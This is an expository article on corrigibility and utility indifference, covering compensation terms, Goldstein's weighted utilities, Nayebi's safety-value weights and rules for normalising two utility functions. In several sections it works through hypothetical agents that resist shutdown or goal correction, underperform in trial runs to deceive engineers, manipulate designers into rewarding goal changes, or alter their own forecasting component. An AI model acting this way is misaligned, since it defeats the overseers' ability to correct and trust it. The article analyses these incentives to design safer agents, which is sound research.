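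The agent's other decisions before the switch change too. Under exact compensation, it was indifferent to ordering wire that would let it make 200 more staples later. If the designers leave in a fraction ε, it in effect values each of those staples at εk paperclips even before the switch. When ε is 0.01 and k is 10, the 200 staples are worth 20 paperclips, so it will give up as many as 20 paperclips to get the wire. It also cares again about which new goal it gets, and prefers goals with high expected scores.

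The zero point of the new utility function also matters, because the agent gains from the arrangement only if it expects positive new utility. If the new function assigns −1 to each faulty staple, the fraction left in is negative, and the agent has a reason to delete the compensation term that ε was supposed to protect.

Adding a fixed bonus to the full compensation term would avoid most of this. With a bonus of 5, the agent expects 1005 from the arrangement whatever k is, so it has a reason to keep the compensation term and no reason to order staple wire. But it would still give up as many as 5 paperclips to make the switch happen, and if the designers added the bonus at every change of goal, it would want many changes.

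### Relying on someone else's forecast

The designers may leave in some of the new utility by accident. Suppose they calculate the compensation from their own forecast of the new utility, and the forecast is too high by a fraction δ. The compensation term subtracts (1 + δ) × 500k, but the agent gets only the 500k it expected, so switching leaves it δ × 500k worse off.

If the engineers forecast 550 staples and the agent expects to make 500, δ is 0.1. With k at 10, the agent expects to lose 500 units by switching. That equals all the paperclips it could make in its last period, so it will resist almost as hard as an uncompensated agent. With k at 0.001, it expects to lose only 0.05 units. If the forecast is too low by the same fraction, the agent expects to gain these amounts and seeks the switch.

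Mistakes about the old utility don't grow with k. If the engineers think that the agent would have made 550 more paperclips when the correct number is 500, the compensation is too high by 50, whether a staple counts for a thousandth of a unit or a thousand units.

The agent's own forecasts avoid the problem even when they are inaccurate. Suppose the agent expects to make 600 staples but will make only 500. It subtracts 600k and expects to gain 600k, so its expected total is still 1000, and it has no reason to seek or resist the switch. Its actual score will be 1000 − 100k, which may be far below what it expected. But it finds this out after the switch, when the compensation term is already fixed.

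An outside forecast also gives the agent a reason to deceive the engineers who make it. If they estimate its output from a trial run, it can work slowly in the trial. If it convinces them that it will make 450 staples instead of 500, it gains 50k, which is 500 units when k is 10. Once the forecast is made, the agent can also order wire for 200 more staples. It keeps the full 200k from these because the engineers subtract nothing for staples they don't know about. The compensation then does nothing to reduce the value of preparing for the new goal.

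Something similar could happen inside the agent if one component makes the forecast for the compensation term and another makes the plans. If the planning component expects the forecast to be 50 staples too low, the agent again expects to gain 50k from switching. If the agent can alter the forecasting component, it has a reason to make the forecast too low. To remove this incentive, the agent has to use the same expectation for planning and for calculating the compensation.

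Errors also interfere with the deliberate shortfall ε. When the designers subtract (1 − ε) of a forecast that is too high by δ, the reward for switching is

500k × [1 − (1 − ε)(1 + δ)].

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the forecast is 2% too high. The expression comes to −4.9k, so the agent has a reason to delete the compensation term and resist the switch, which ε was meant to prevent. Changing k makes this incentive stronger or weaker but cannot reverse it. The designers need an ε slightly larger than their likely error, and if forecasts are off by 20%, that leaves a large share of the new utility in the total. They could then limit its effect by choosing a very small k, since k doesn't affect how the agent ranks its options once it is a staple-maker.

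### Adding two rewards together

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, the robot that maximised the sum of its door and bar rewards gave everybody a wristband unless a drink was worth less than 1/297 of a point. To derive this threshold, let a correct sale be worth s points instead of 1, with a loss of s points for serving someone without a wristband. The penalties at the door stay at 1 point.

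In one example, a person looks too young to drink and is under age with probability 2/3. A human checks one person in a hundred.

- If the robot refuses a wristband, it has a 1/300 chance of a penalty. The person also has a 1/300 chance of reaching the bar with a wristband, because a human who finds the mistake will hand one over.
- If the robot gives a wristband, it has a 2/300 chance of a penalty. The person then keeps the wristband with a probability of 298/300.

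Giving the wristband loses the robot an extra 1/300 of a point on average and raises the chance of a sale by 297/300. The robot therefore gives wristbands to people who look too young when s is above 1/297. It always gives them to people who look old enough, so everybody gets one when s is above this value.

With s at 1, the bar reward is almost 300 times too large, because the robot makes a sale almost every time it gives someone a wristband and humans catch few of its mistakes. This is easy to miss because a sale and a mistake each count for one point. If the designers kept s at 1 and relied on more checks, a human would have to check three people in four for going by appearance to do as well as giving everybody a wristband.

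The corrective reward makes s irrelevant at the door only if the robot subtracts the full forecast. If it subtracts a fraction 1 − ε of the forecast, each sale is worth εs to it while it is still handing out wristbands, and it gives them to everybody once εs is above 1/297. If a drink is worth 1 point, ε must be below about 0.0034 for the robot to go by appearance, so even 0.01 is too large.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose methods that change what the bar reward depends on, so that giving someone a wristband doesn't make them a more profitable customer. They prove that the robot then behaves well with the original rewards. With other values of s, some of these methods still depend on the unit.

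In one method, called a policy counterfactual, the robot earns s for serving people who would have a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID, and loses s for serving anyone else. The reward depends only on the person's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. Asking for ID is still useful, because it reveals the person's age, which helps the robot decide whom to serve at the bar.

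Suppose someone looks old enough. If the robot goes by appearance, it can expect to earn 101s/300 at the bar and loses 1/300 at the door. If it checks the ID, it can expect to earn 200s/300 and loses 1. Checking is better when s is above 299/99, or about 3. The threshold is the same for people who look too young, so above it the robot asks everybody for ID. The venue may well want this if serving a teenager is a serious matter. But in choosing s, the designers set the exchange rate between inconvenience at the door and correct sales.

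Another method, the causal counterfactual, counts a drink only if a human has checked the customer's ID. It rewards serving those who were old enough and penalises serving those who weren't. The human corrects any wrong wristband, so the robot's actions at the door don't change which of the checked customers have one. Asking for ID doesn't help it at the bar either. The value of s therefore has no effect on the robot's decisions at the door, as with exact compensation, and the robot never asks for ID, however large the penalty for a wrong sale.

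### The branch with the highest score

The robot that gives everybody a wristband has a bar reward that depends on an event it can influence. An AI can have a similar problem when it tries to learn what a person wants. Armstrong's post *Heroin model* describes an AI that can either force heroin on somebody or leave them alone. The person will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on them, and will mildly avoid it otherwise. At first the AI thinks that people probably dislike heroin, so it does nothing. Then it learns exactly how the person would react in either case.

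The AI assumes that the person's preferences are fixed and that they act on them rationally. Only one of the utility functions it considers fits both reactions, a compound function with one branch for each thing the AI might do. If the AI forces heroin on the person, they strongly prefer having it, and otherwise they mildly prefer to avoid it. *Heroin model* gives the outcomes in these branches the values 2 and 1, so the AI forces heroin on the person. It treats their preferences as a historical fact that it cannot change, but its action makes them an addict.

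A commenter objected that the AI has no evidence for these values. The person never chooses whether the AI forces the drug on them, so their behaviour would be the same if every outcome in the heroin branch were worth 1000 less. The AI would then compare −998 with 1 and leave them alone. The commenter's example moves the zero of one branch, but changing the unit can have the same effect. If we divide the values in the heroin branch by four, it is worth 0.5 and the AI again does nothing. So what the AI does depends on numbers that come from its prior assumptions, and it could not correct them however long it watched the person.

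Armstrong agreed that utility functions should be normalised in some way before they are compared. He also said that an AI with a compound utility function chooses the branch where the utility is easiest to satisfy. The commenter objected that addicts might want twice as much heroin as the AI can provide, which would make their preferences harder to satisfy, yet the AI might still prefer that branch. I think the commenter is right. The AI picks the branch with the highest expected score, and whether a high score means an easily satisfied person depends on the unit of that branch.

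The commenter suggested using the person's own behaviour to compare the branches. If someone can influence which branch comes about and tries to bring about one of them, the AI has evidence that they prefer it. If they do nothing either way, the AI should value the two branches equally, which would leave it with no reason to influence the event. One person's choices supply the comparison here, as they did for the donor's rate of a tenth of a pound between the two charities. But this method requires that the person can influence the event, and the person in Armstrong's example can't influence whether the AI uses force.

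### Compensating an agent that should want to learn

Armstrong has tried to combine compensation with an incentive to learn. In *Learning values versus indifference*, an AI is unsure which of two utility functions is correct and can ask people. An ordinary AI has an incentive to ask, because it does better when it knows its goal. But it also has an incentive to influence the answer if it could score more under one function than the other. An indifferent AI has neither incentive, because it expects the same total whatever it learns.

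As a compromise, he suggested using compensation to equalize the best achievable scores under the two functions. The AI would still want an answer but wouldn't care which one it got. He wrote that the approach seemed to have many problems and that he couldn't get it to work.

He did not list the problems, but a version with paperclips and staples shows where some of them could come from. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that its designers want paperclips or staples. It can make 500 of either in its last period, and a staple is worth k = 10. The best achievable score is 500 for paperclips and 5000 for staples, so the designers deduct 4500 if the answer is staples. The agent then expects 500 whichever answer it gets, but at most 250 if it doesn't get one. So it wants to ask and has no reason to influence the answer, which is what Armstrong wanted.

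If half of the paperclip wire is rusty, though, the best score for paperclips falls to 250 and the agent would prefer to be told that staples are the right goal. A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why the designers couldn't normalise the rewards so that the best policy under each function scores 1 and the worst scores 0. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter explained that the agent cares about what it can still achieve, which depends on what has happened so far as well as on the environment it started in. After the rust, the best it could achieve for paperclips would be 0.5 on that scale, so it would still prefer to be told that the goal is staples.

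The scale factor k also affects what the agent does if it has to start work before it gets an answer. The deduction of 4500 applies whenever staples are the right goal, whatever the agent has made, so it doesn't affect which product the agent chooses. If k is 10 and p is the probability that staples are right, making staples adds 5000p to the agent's expected score and making paperclips adds 500(1 − p), so the agent makes staples whenever p is above 1/11. If k were 1, the threshold would be 1/2.

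## Adding the old and the new utility with weights

An agent that is unsure whether its designers want paperclips or staples can add the two utility functions, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one. An agent can also add two functions when it knows which goal it has now and which it will have later. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes such a sum for people whose values change, and Simon Goldstein, who gives the paperclip example in a draft, adapts it for AI. With such a sum, the agent may accept a new goal without a compensation term, depending on the weights and the scale factor k.

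### One person, several sets of values

Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued, so that time with a child would matter more to him than time with friends. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he argues that someone in this position should take account of both their present and future values. In a later summary, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of selves who make up one person.

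Under his rule, each of the person's past, present and future selves assigns a utility to each possible outcome. For each outcome, the person multiplies each self's utility by a weight for that self, with weights that add up to 1, and adds the results. They then choose the option for which this sum has the highest expected value.

The agent uses their present beliefs for the probabilities, because those should already reflect whatever they know about their past and future beliefs. Pettigrew compares this to deciding for a group. Since all the members want to believe the truth, they can't complain if the decider relies on his own well-informed beliefs, but they could complain if he considered only his own utilities.

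In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now assigns police work a utility of 3 and conservation 5. Her values will stay the same if she goes into conservation. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then assign police work a utility of 10. Ignoring her past utilities, let w be the weight on her later utilities and 1 − w the weight on her present ones. Conservation scores 5 and police work scores 3(1 − w) + 10w, so she should join the police if w is above 2/7.

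This threshold assumes that her present and later utilities are on the same scale. If we halve the later police officer's utility function, her preferences don't change, but police work now scores 3(1 − w) + 5w. That is below 5 for every w less than 1, so Aneri should choose conservation.

### Comparing a person with their later self

R. A. Briggs argued in 2015 that the old difficulty of comparing different people's utilities also arises when comparing one person's utilities before and after a transformative experience. Pettigrew credits Briggs with being the first to raise this problem and considers several solutions.

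The economist John Harsanyi suggested that someone who knows two people well could imagine being each of them, and so compare being one in one outcome with being the other in another. Aneri could try this with her future self, but the hardest decisions often involve large changes of values, which make the future self hard to imagine. Pettigrew also rejects the rule that everyone's worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, because someone could then raise their utility for a lemon ice cream by imagining a more horrible worst outcome.

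Another idea is to fix the zero and the unit of Aneri's later scale with two things that she will value as much after joining the police as she does now, such as chocolate and vanilla ice cream. This fixes at most the unit. A complete outcome includes her job as well as her ice cream, and she will value the job differently, so only the difference that the flavour makes can stay the same.

The weighted sum depends on where we set the zero of the new utility function. If we add 4 to all the utilities Aneri would have as a police officer, the total for police work rises by 4w. The total for conservation stays the same, because she has that utility function only if she joins the police.

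Pettigrew's solution is to compare a change in Aneri's utility over time with a difference between two of her present utilities. Suppose she now assigns 2 to being a police officer who eats vanilla ice cream and 3 to being one who eats chocolate. She judges that joining the police will raise her utility for the chocolate outcome by as much as this difference, so her later utility for that outcome must be 4. A similar judgement about another outcome gives a second point on her later scale, and two points determine its zero and unit.

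Aneri can make these judgements only if her desires have strengths that she can compare. Pettigrew thinks they do, since people feel more hope and disappointment about things they want more, and take bigger risks to get them. A staple-maker's k doesn't measure any such strength, since it has no effect on the risks the agent takes for staples. Designers who use Pettigrew's rule for such a machine have to choose the exchange rate themselves.

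### A paperclip-maker that averages its goals

Goldstein gives the agent's present and future utility functions a weight of 1/2 each. With k at 10, switching is worth 500 under the old function and 5000 under the new one, for an average of 2750. If the agent keeps its goal, its present and future functions are the same, and both give 1000. The agent therefore prefers to switch.

With equal weights, switching scores 250 + 250k, which is more than 1000 only if k is above 3. Goldstein therefore requires sweetening, where the designers offer a new utility function with larger numbers for comparable work. He suggests giving AIs "dull" utility functions at first, to leave room for later increases.

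He also requires that the AI trust its designers to install the function they promise, though it can have some doubts. He calculates that if each choice leads to the intended goal only nine times in ten, switching scores 2525 and keeping the goal scores 925.

But an agent that responds to sweetening has a reason to bring it about. Suppose it could spend its last period getting its designers to change its utility function so that each paperclip counts for 10 instead of 1, and make no more paperclips. The 500 it already has would be worth 500 under the old function and 5000 under the new one, so it would score 2750, compared with 1000 if it went on working. The two functions express the same preferences, yet the agent would give up half its total output to switch from one to the other. Goldstein calls this reward hacking, and warns that the agent might manipulate people to achieve it.

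### Lower weights for sweetened utilities

Pettigrew has a similar worry about people. If all of a person's selves have equal weight, the person may have to choose whichever career would best shape their values to fit it. He suggests giving a future self less weight the further its utility function is from the present one. Goldstein adapts this by giving less weight to a function that assigns more utility to each staple.

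To find the weight that makes the agent indifferent, let w now be the weight on the new utility function and 1 − w the weight on the old one. Switching scores 500(1 − w) + 500kw, and keeping the goal still scores 1000. The two are equal when

1 − w + kw = 2, which gives w = 1/(k − 1).

The weight is about 0.11 when k is 10 and about 0.01 when k is 100. Goldstein's Theorem 1 extends the calculation to actions that only make a switch more or less likely. If the agent can end up with only one of two goals, the probabilities cancel and the weight is the same.

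After a switch, each paperclip adds 1 − w to the agent's averaged score and each staple adds kw:

| Scale factor k | Weight w on the new utility | Value of a paperclip | Value of a staple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 1.111 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| 1000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.001 |

When k is large, the designers multiply the value of a staple by k and then divide it by almost the same number, so the weight mostly undoes their choice of unit. The agent therefore values a staple about as much as a paperclip, and because it can make 500 of either, it is indifferent.

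When k is below 2, no weight between 0 and 1 makes the agent indifferent, because a weighted average of 500 and 500k lies between those two numbers, and both are below 1000. If k is 1.5, the formula gives a weight of 2 on the new utility and −1 on the old, so after a switch every paperclip would lower the score. If k is 1, the formula has no solution. But the compensation term works for every k because it can add whatever is missing from the total.

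The right weight also depends on what the agent can produce. Suppose k is 10 and the agent can order wire for 200 more staples. If w stays at 1/9, these staples add about 222 to the value of switching, so the agent has a reason to order the wire and then seek the switch. If the designers lower w to 1/13, switching scores 1000 again, but the agent now gains nothing from the wire. Like an agent with exact compensation, it is then indifferent to preparing for its new goal.

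Pettigrew's idea of distance is a poor guide to the weights when designers want to correct an agent's goal. They most need the agent to accept a correction when its goal is badly wrong, and the right goal may then be very different. If distance measures differences in values, the agent gives the new utility little weight and resists the correction. If distance depends on the size of the utility numbers, u and 10u are far apart even though they express the same preferences.

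Goldstein argues that his approach is more general than that of Soares and colleagues, which needs further adjustment for each new goal. A commenter on *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, the forum version of his draft, replied that other indifference methods can handle repeated changes. The commenter is right about Armstrong's formula, which applies to any series of goals. Hudson's method is also meant to work for nearly any goal. Goldstein's own remedy, however, needs a new weight for each new utility function.

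### A penalty on effort

In Goldstein's other remedy, the agent averages its old and new utilities when it evaluates actions that take little effort, and uses its present utility alone for all other actions. Accepting the designers' offer is easy, so with k at 10 and equal weights the agent scores it at 2750 and accepts. Manipulating the designers into making an offer takes more effort, so the agent counts only the paperclips it would end up with and prefers to keep making them. The designers can make a change of goal difficult unless they want it to happen.

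Effort here could mean the amount of computation an action uses. In reply to a commenter, Goldstein also suggested counting the basic actions that make up a larger one, but he called both ideas "sketchy". He measures the effort of actions rather than outcomes because an agent could produce an outcome as a side effect of something else, which would make the effort behind it hard to determine.

He admits that the penalty wouldn't stop an AI that can easily rewrite its own utility function. It also allows what he calls low-grade manipulation, easy and innocent-looking actions that slightly raise the chance of a switch. With k at 10 and equal weights, switching scores 1750 more than keeping the goal. A casual remark that makes a switch one percentage point more likely is worth 17.5 units, so the agent would give up 17 paperclips to make it. Goldstein would reduce this incentive by also lowering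 the weight on sweetened utilities. But if the weight makes the agent exactly indifferent, the agent has no reason to manipulate anyone and the penalty on effort is unnecessary.

An agent could also divide a difficult plan into many easy steps. It would then use the average to evaluate each step but its present utility to evaluate the whole plan, which could make its decisions inconsistent. Goldstein suggests setting a plan's threshold to the sum of its steps' thresholds. This removes the inconsistency, but a plan made entirely of easy steps then always counts as easy, however much manipulation it involves.

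The agent might also look for manipulation that falls just below the threshold. Goldstein replies that the search itself takes effort. That may deter the agent from searching, but it doesn't help if the agent comes across an easy method while doing something else.

When another commenter asked whether such an agent could be described as maximising a more complicated utility function, Goldstein agreed that it could, but thought what mattered was whether the resulting AI was safer. But if the designers later wanted to correct the weights or the effort threshold, such an agent would evaluate the change by its existing rule and might resist it.

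### Weights so far apart that one goal dominates

Designers could instead give one goal so much weight that the others can never outweigh it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for an assistant that can act immediately, wait for a human's approval or shut itself down. Acting immediately disables its off switch. The assistant's score is a weighted sum of five utilities, starting with the one that has the most weight:

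- U1 is +1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it acts or shuts itself down.
- U2 is 0 if the assistant leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
- U3 is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
- U4 is 0 if the assistant has no side effects on a chosen set of other goals, and can fall to −1 if it does.
- U5 is the ordinary value of the task, which lies between −B and B.

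If w1 to w5 are the weights, the first must satisfy

w1 > w3 + w4/2 + B × w5.

Nayebi derives this by comparing the worst case of waiting with the best case of acting. In the worst case of waiting, the assistant lies, has the largest possible side effects and gets −B from the task, which scores w1 − w3 − w4 − B × w5. In the best case of acting, it tells the truth, has no side effects and gets B from the task, which scores −w1 + w3 + B × w5. Waiting always scores more if w1 satisfies the condition.

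The other two conditions are w3 > w4/2 + B × w5, which makes the assistant tell the truth, and w4 > 2B × w5/c, which makes it avoid side effects. Here c is the size of the smallest penalty for a side effect. If B and c are both 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

The bound B appears in every condition, multiplied by w5. Suppose the designers multiply the task utility by ten but leave the weights alone, so that B becomes 10. Waiting can now score as little as −10 and acting as much as 7, so the guarantee no longer holds. Dividing w5 by ten restores it. The designers must therefore know the unit of the task utility and the most the task could be worth to tell whether the gaps between the weights are large enough.

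If the task utility has no upper limit, no finite set of weights is enough. An agent that values every paperclip at 1 might find an opportunity to make so many that they outweigh any fixed reward for waiting. Nayebi notes that designers can scale or clip the task utility to fit a chosen range. Of the two, only clipping can make an infinite range finite, but it changes the agent's preferences. If the utility is clipped at 1000 paperclips, the agent no longer prefers 2000 to 1000.

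A strict priority order would avoid the need for a bound. The agent would compare its options by U1 and use the next utility only to break ties. However, such preferences can violate continuity, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and then no single utility function can represent them.

Even a small weight on the task can affect what the assistant does. In Nayebi's proof, once the assistant is waiting, telling the truth and avoiding side effects, it chooses the true message with the best expected result for the task, given how the human is likely to respond. The assistant can therefore still influence the human by choosing which truths to tell, unless the rule on side effects leaves only one message.

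Nayebi also allows for errors in the utilities that the assistant learns. With the weights above, if the assistant's learned score is never wrong by more than 0.01 and it plans perfectly, the chance that it breaks one of the safety rules is at most about 9%. This limit is lower when the gaps between the weights are larger. But designers can't lower it by multiplying all five weights by ten, because the same mistake in any of the utilities then produces an error ten times as large.

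The guarantee is harder to obtain over many rounds, because breaking a rule now might bring a larger reward later. Let γ be the discount factor, so a reward one round later counts γ times as much as the same reward now. Nayebi's proof requires the gain from following the rules now to exceed the largest possible loss over all later rounds. When γ is 1/2, an endless series of later rounds counts as much as the present one, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Increasing w1 doesn't help, because it also increases what the assistant could lose in later rounds.

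Nayebi acknowledges that a larger w1 is not enough when γ is 1/2 or more, and proposes clipping the rewards. But clipping the task reward doesn't change w1's contribution to later rounds. Clipping the total reward to the same range in every round doesn't work either, because it limits the gain now as well as the possible loss later. Reinforcement learning often uses discount factors of about 0.99, at which the later rounds together can count 99 times as much as the present one. An assistant with that discount factor might still behave well, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

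In a January 2026 workshop version, Nayebi adds a side-effect penalty for changes to the assistant's own utilities or weights, including changes that it gets a human to make. This gives the assistant a reason not to seek sweetening. The penalty depends on the difference between what happens when the assistant acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing, so the assistant also incurs it by preventing a change that humans are already about to make. The assistant therefore has a reason to avoid both causing and preventing a change, but only if the penalty is larger than any task utility it could gain by interfering. The designers again need a bound on the task utility, in the unit they have chosen for it.

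## Rules for putting two utility functions on one scale

In the weighted sums so far, the designers chose the unit of each utility function themselves. A normalization rule replaces that choice with a calculation. It starts from an option set, which lists the outcomes or policies the agent could choose between, and measures how far apart each utility function places them. If N(u) is this measurement for the old utility and N(v) is the same for the new one, the agent maximises

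u/N(u) + v/N(v),

with weights on the two terms if one goal should count for more.

If the designers replace v with kv + d, N(v) becomes k times as large, so k cancels and d adds the same amount to every option. The agent will therefore behave the same way whether the designers value a staple at 0.001 or 1000. But its behaviour now depends on the option set.

Suppose the paperclip-maker has two options: keeping its goal yields 1000 units of old utility and none of the new, while switching yields 500 of the old and 500,000 of the new. If the rule scales the gap between the best and worst options to 1 under each function, switching loses 1 and gains 1, so the agent is indifferent. Suppose it could also scrap every paperclip and make nothing. The gap grows to 1000 under the old utility and stays at 500,000 under the new one. Keeping the goal then scores 1 and switching scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5,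 so adding an option the agent would never take makes it prefer to switch.

### Five measures of spread

Armstrong worked on normalization rules with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, who study decisions under moral uncertainty. His post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes five rules. The option set contains all the agent's deterministic policies, each scored by its expected utility. Four of the rules also need a probability for each policy, and if the set is finite, these probabilities can all be equal.

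| Rule | N(u) | What counts as 1 under both functions |
|---|---|---|
| Range | best − worst | The gap between the best and worst options |
| Mean to best | best − mean | The gain from a random option to the best |
| Worst to mean | mean − worst | The gain from the worst option to a random one |
| Variance | square root of the average of (u − mean)² | The standard deviation |
| Mean difference | average of \|u(x) − u(y)\| for random options x and y | The average gap between two random options |

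If a function gives every option the same value, N is zero and none of the rules works. Armstrong leaves such functions out, since the agent can't affect their values.

The range rule is the oldest of these in economics. *Fair Utilitarianism* traces it to a 1951 work in which Kenneth Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan. Armstrong calls it the dumbest of the five and doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter so much. He prefers the mean-to-best rule, because an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. But he admits that the group found no rule better than the others in every way.

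A small example, this reference's own, shows that the choice of rule can matter. An agent has four options, two of them identical:

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

Choosing A over C gains 10 units of u and loses 8 units of v. With equal weights, the agent therefore picks A if a unit of v counts for less than 1.25 units of u. The exchange rate is N(u)/N(v):

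| Rule | N(u) | N(v) | Units of u per unit of v | Score of A | Score of C or D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | A |
| Variance | 4.33 | 4.56 | 0.95 | 2.75 | 2.20 | A |
| Mean difference | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.79 | 3.09 | 2.11 | A |
| Worst to mean | 2.50 | 5.50 | 0.45 | 4.36 | 1.82 | A |
| Mean to best | 7.50 | 4.50 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 2.22 | C or D |

The mean-to-best rule gives a different answer because a random choice scores fairly well under v. Half of the options score 10, so the best option is only 4.5 units above the mean. Dividing v by this small difference gives each unit of v more weight.

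### What an agent would pay

Armstrong's 2019 post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* gives most of these rules a common interpretation. N(u) is the most that an agent following u would pay to change a decision that someone or something is about to make. A commenter explained that the agent pays utility by accepting a loss outside the decision.

- Range: the agent pays to take the decision away from a nemesis that wants u to be as low as possible.
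- Mean to best: the agent pays to take the decision away from a random process.
- Worst to mean: the agent pays to have the random process decide instead of the nemesis.
- Mean difference: the agent draws two options at random and pays to get the better one instead of the worse. N(u) is the average payment.

In the four-option example, an agent that follows u would give up 7.5 units to replace a random choice with its own, and one that follows v would give up 4.5. The variance rule can't be interpreted this way because it squares the differences.

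This makes it easier to see what each rule equates, but it doesn't justify equating them. The 7.5 is in units of u and the 4.5 is in units of v, so someone still has to decide that the two payments count as equal.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving one dollar the same value under every utility function. If a dollar buys wire for 50 paperclips or 20 staples, a staple then counts for 2.5 paperclips. The agent's effort could also serve as the currency. The paperclip-maker can make 500 of either product in its last period, so a staple would then count for one paperclip. Because the two currencies give different ratios, the designers would have to choose a currency.

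Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar depends only on the agent's present situation, so two very similar utility functions could get very different weights. The commenter replied that most decisions are about small changes to the present situation, whereas the range rule depends on outcomes that are very far from happening. They accepted that a function that hardly values dollars would get an enormous weight, and suggested using a small share of everything the person owns instead of dollars alone.

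The commenter then noticed a worse problem. Suppose one function's utility is the logarithm of the dollars spent on it. When spending is x dollars, another dollar adds about 1/x utility. The method divides by this amount, so the function's weight is proportional to x. Spending less lowers the weight, which is a reason to spend even less, until the function gets nothing. The commenter still thought the method reasonable for learning what a person values, but not for someone unsure which moral theory is right.

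### Rules that look at both functions together

All five rules in the table are individual, meaning they calculate N(u) without using v. Collective rules use both functions. Some come from bargaining theory and start from a default, which is what happens if two parties fail to agree.

In the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, we first find the most that each party could gain over the default. We then choose the outcome that gives both parties the same fraction of their own maximum gain, with that fraction as large as possible. If B is the default in the four-option example, each function could gain at most 10. A lottery with a 5/9 chance of A and a 4/9 chance of C gives each function an expected 5.56, and no lottery gives both a larger equal share.

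A weighted sum can never rank this lottery above both A and C, because the lottery's score is an average of theirs. The lottery can at best tie with both, which happens when a unit of v counts for 1.25 units of u. Armstrong notes that, in general, an outcome that can't be improved for one function without making it worse for another maximises some weighted sum, though it may tie with others.

The mutual-worth solution adds the utilities, with N(u) equal to the utility of the best option minus the utility of the default. If B is the default, N(u) is 10 for both utility functions and the agent picks A, as it does under the range rule. N(u) is what an agent that follows u would be willing to pay to make all the decisions itself instead of accepting the default.

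A default is hard to choose for a change of goals. With the obvious default, where the agent keeps its old goal, the old utility is already as high as it can be, so N(u) is zero and the sum is undefined.

### The random dictator

The mean-to-best rule depends on what counts as a random policy, and Armstrong came to see this as a serious weakness. If an agent acts by typing, typing at random would produce short commands more often than long ones. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it isn't clear whether to count them as two options or twenty-one. A random policy also includes options that are bad under every function, such as B.

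Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) replaces the random policy from his earlier post with a random dictator. The dictator picks one of the utility functions at random, according to their probabilities, and follows the best policy for that function. N(u) is the best possible value of u minus its expected value under the dictator. If each function's best policy is also best for u, N(u) is zero. In that case, Armstrong chooses among the policies that are best for u, using the other functions to break ties.

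In the four-option example, the dictator chooses A half the time and C or D the other half. Its expected u is therefore 5 and its expected v is 6, so N(u) is 5 and N(v) is 4. A scores 10/5 + 2/4 = 2.5 and C scores 10/4 = 2.5, so they tie. With two equally likely functions, each N is half the drop in that function's value when the other function's best option replaces its own, so the two best options always tie. The rule is decisive only when a compromise option outscores both. For example, an option worth 6 under u and 8 under v would score 3.2.

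Copies of an option no longer matter, because the number of options doesn't affect what the dictator chooses, but the probabilities now enter the calculation twice. Suppose the probability of u is 0.9. The dictator follows u 90% of the time, so on average it falls short of the best u by 0.1 × 10 = 1 and of the best v by 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. When the agent also weights the normalised functions by probability, choosing A over C gains 0.9 × 10/1 = 9 from u and loses about 0.1 × 8/7.2 = 0.11 from v. The ratio is 81 to 1, although u is only nine times as likely as v. Armstrong noticed this double counting and found that the obvious fixes made the combined utility jump at extreme probabilities. He wasn't sure how serious the problem was.

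Another commenter asked when to calculate N. If the agent calculates N while it expects to make 500 staples and then finds wire for 50,000, staples will dominate its decisions. Armstrong suggested a separate N for each amount of wire the agent might find. But then each staple counts for less when the agent can make more of them.

### Armstrong's axioms

Armstrong compared the five individual rules by asking which of six conditions they meet:

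- Continuity: the combined utility changes gradually as the probabilities of the functions change.
- Symmetry: changing the labels of the options makes no difference.
- Utility reflection: a function and its exact reverse have the same N.
- Cloning indifference: adding a copy of an option, with the same value under every function, makes no difference.
- Weak irrelevance: suppose the agent will make one of two observations before it acts, and has equivalent choices either way. Ruling out one of the observations makes no difference.
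- Strong irrelevance: the same holds when the agent might instead make a third observation that does matter.

All five rules meet continuity and symmetry. Continuity doesn't stop the agent's choice from jumping. Under the range rule in the four-option example, it switches from C to A when the weight on u passes 4/9. The rules differ on the other conditions:

| Rule | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
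|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Mean to best | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Worst to mean | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Variance | Meets | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Mean difference | Meets | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the four-option example, the best option's u is 7.5 above the mean, but if we reverse u, the best option is only 2.5 above the mean. The mean-to-best rule therefore fails reflection, because it gives the reversed function three times as much weight per unit.

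Cloning an option can change the agent's choice under both rules. D is a copy of C, and if we remove it, A scores 1.83 and C scores 1.67 under mean to best, so the agent now picks A. Under the variance rule, adding three copies of A lowers A's score to 2.54, below C's 2.59, so the agent no longer picks A.

We can test weak irrelevance by letting the agent see the result of a coin toss before it chooses. Neither utility function depends on the coin, but the agent now has 16 policies, one for each pair of choices after heads and tails. The variance of each function halves, so the exchange rate under the variance rule stays at 0.95. Under the mean difference rule, it rises from 0.79 to 0.86.

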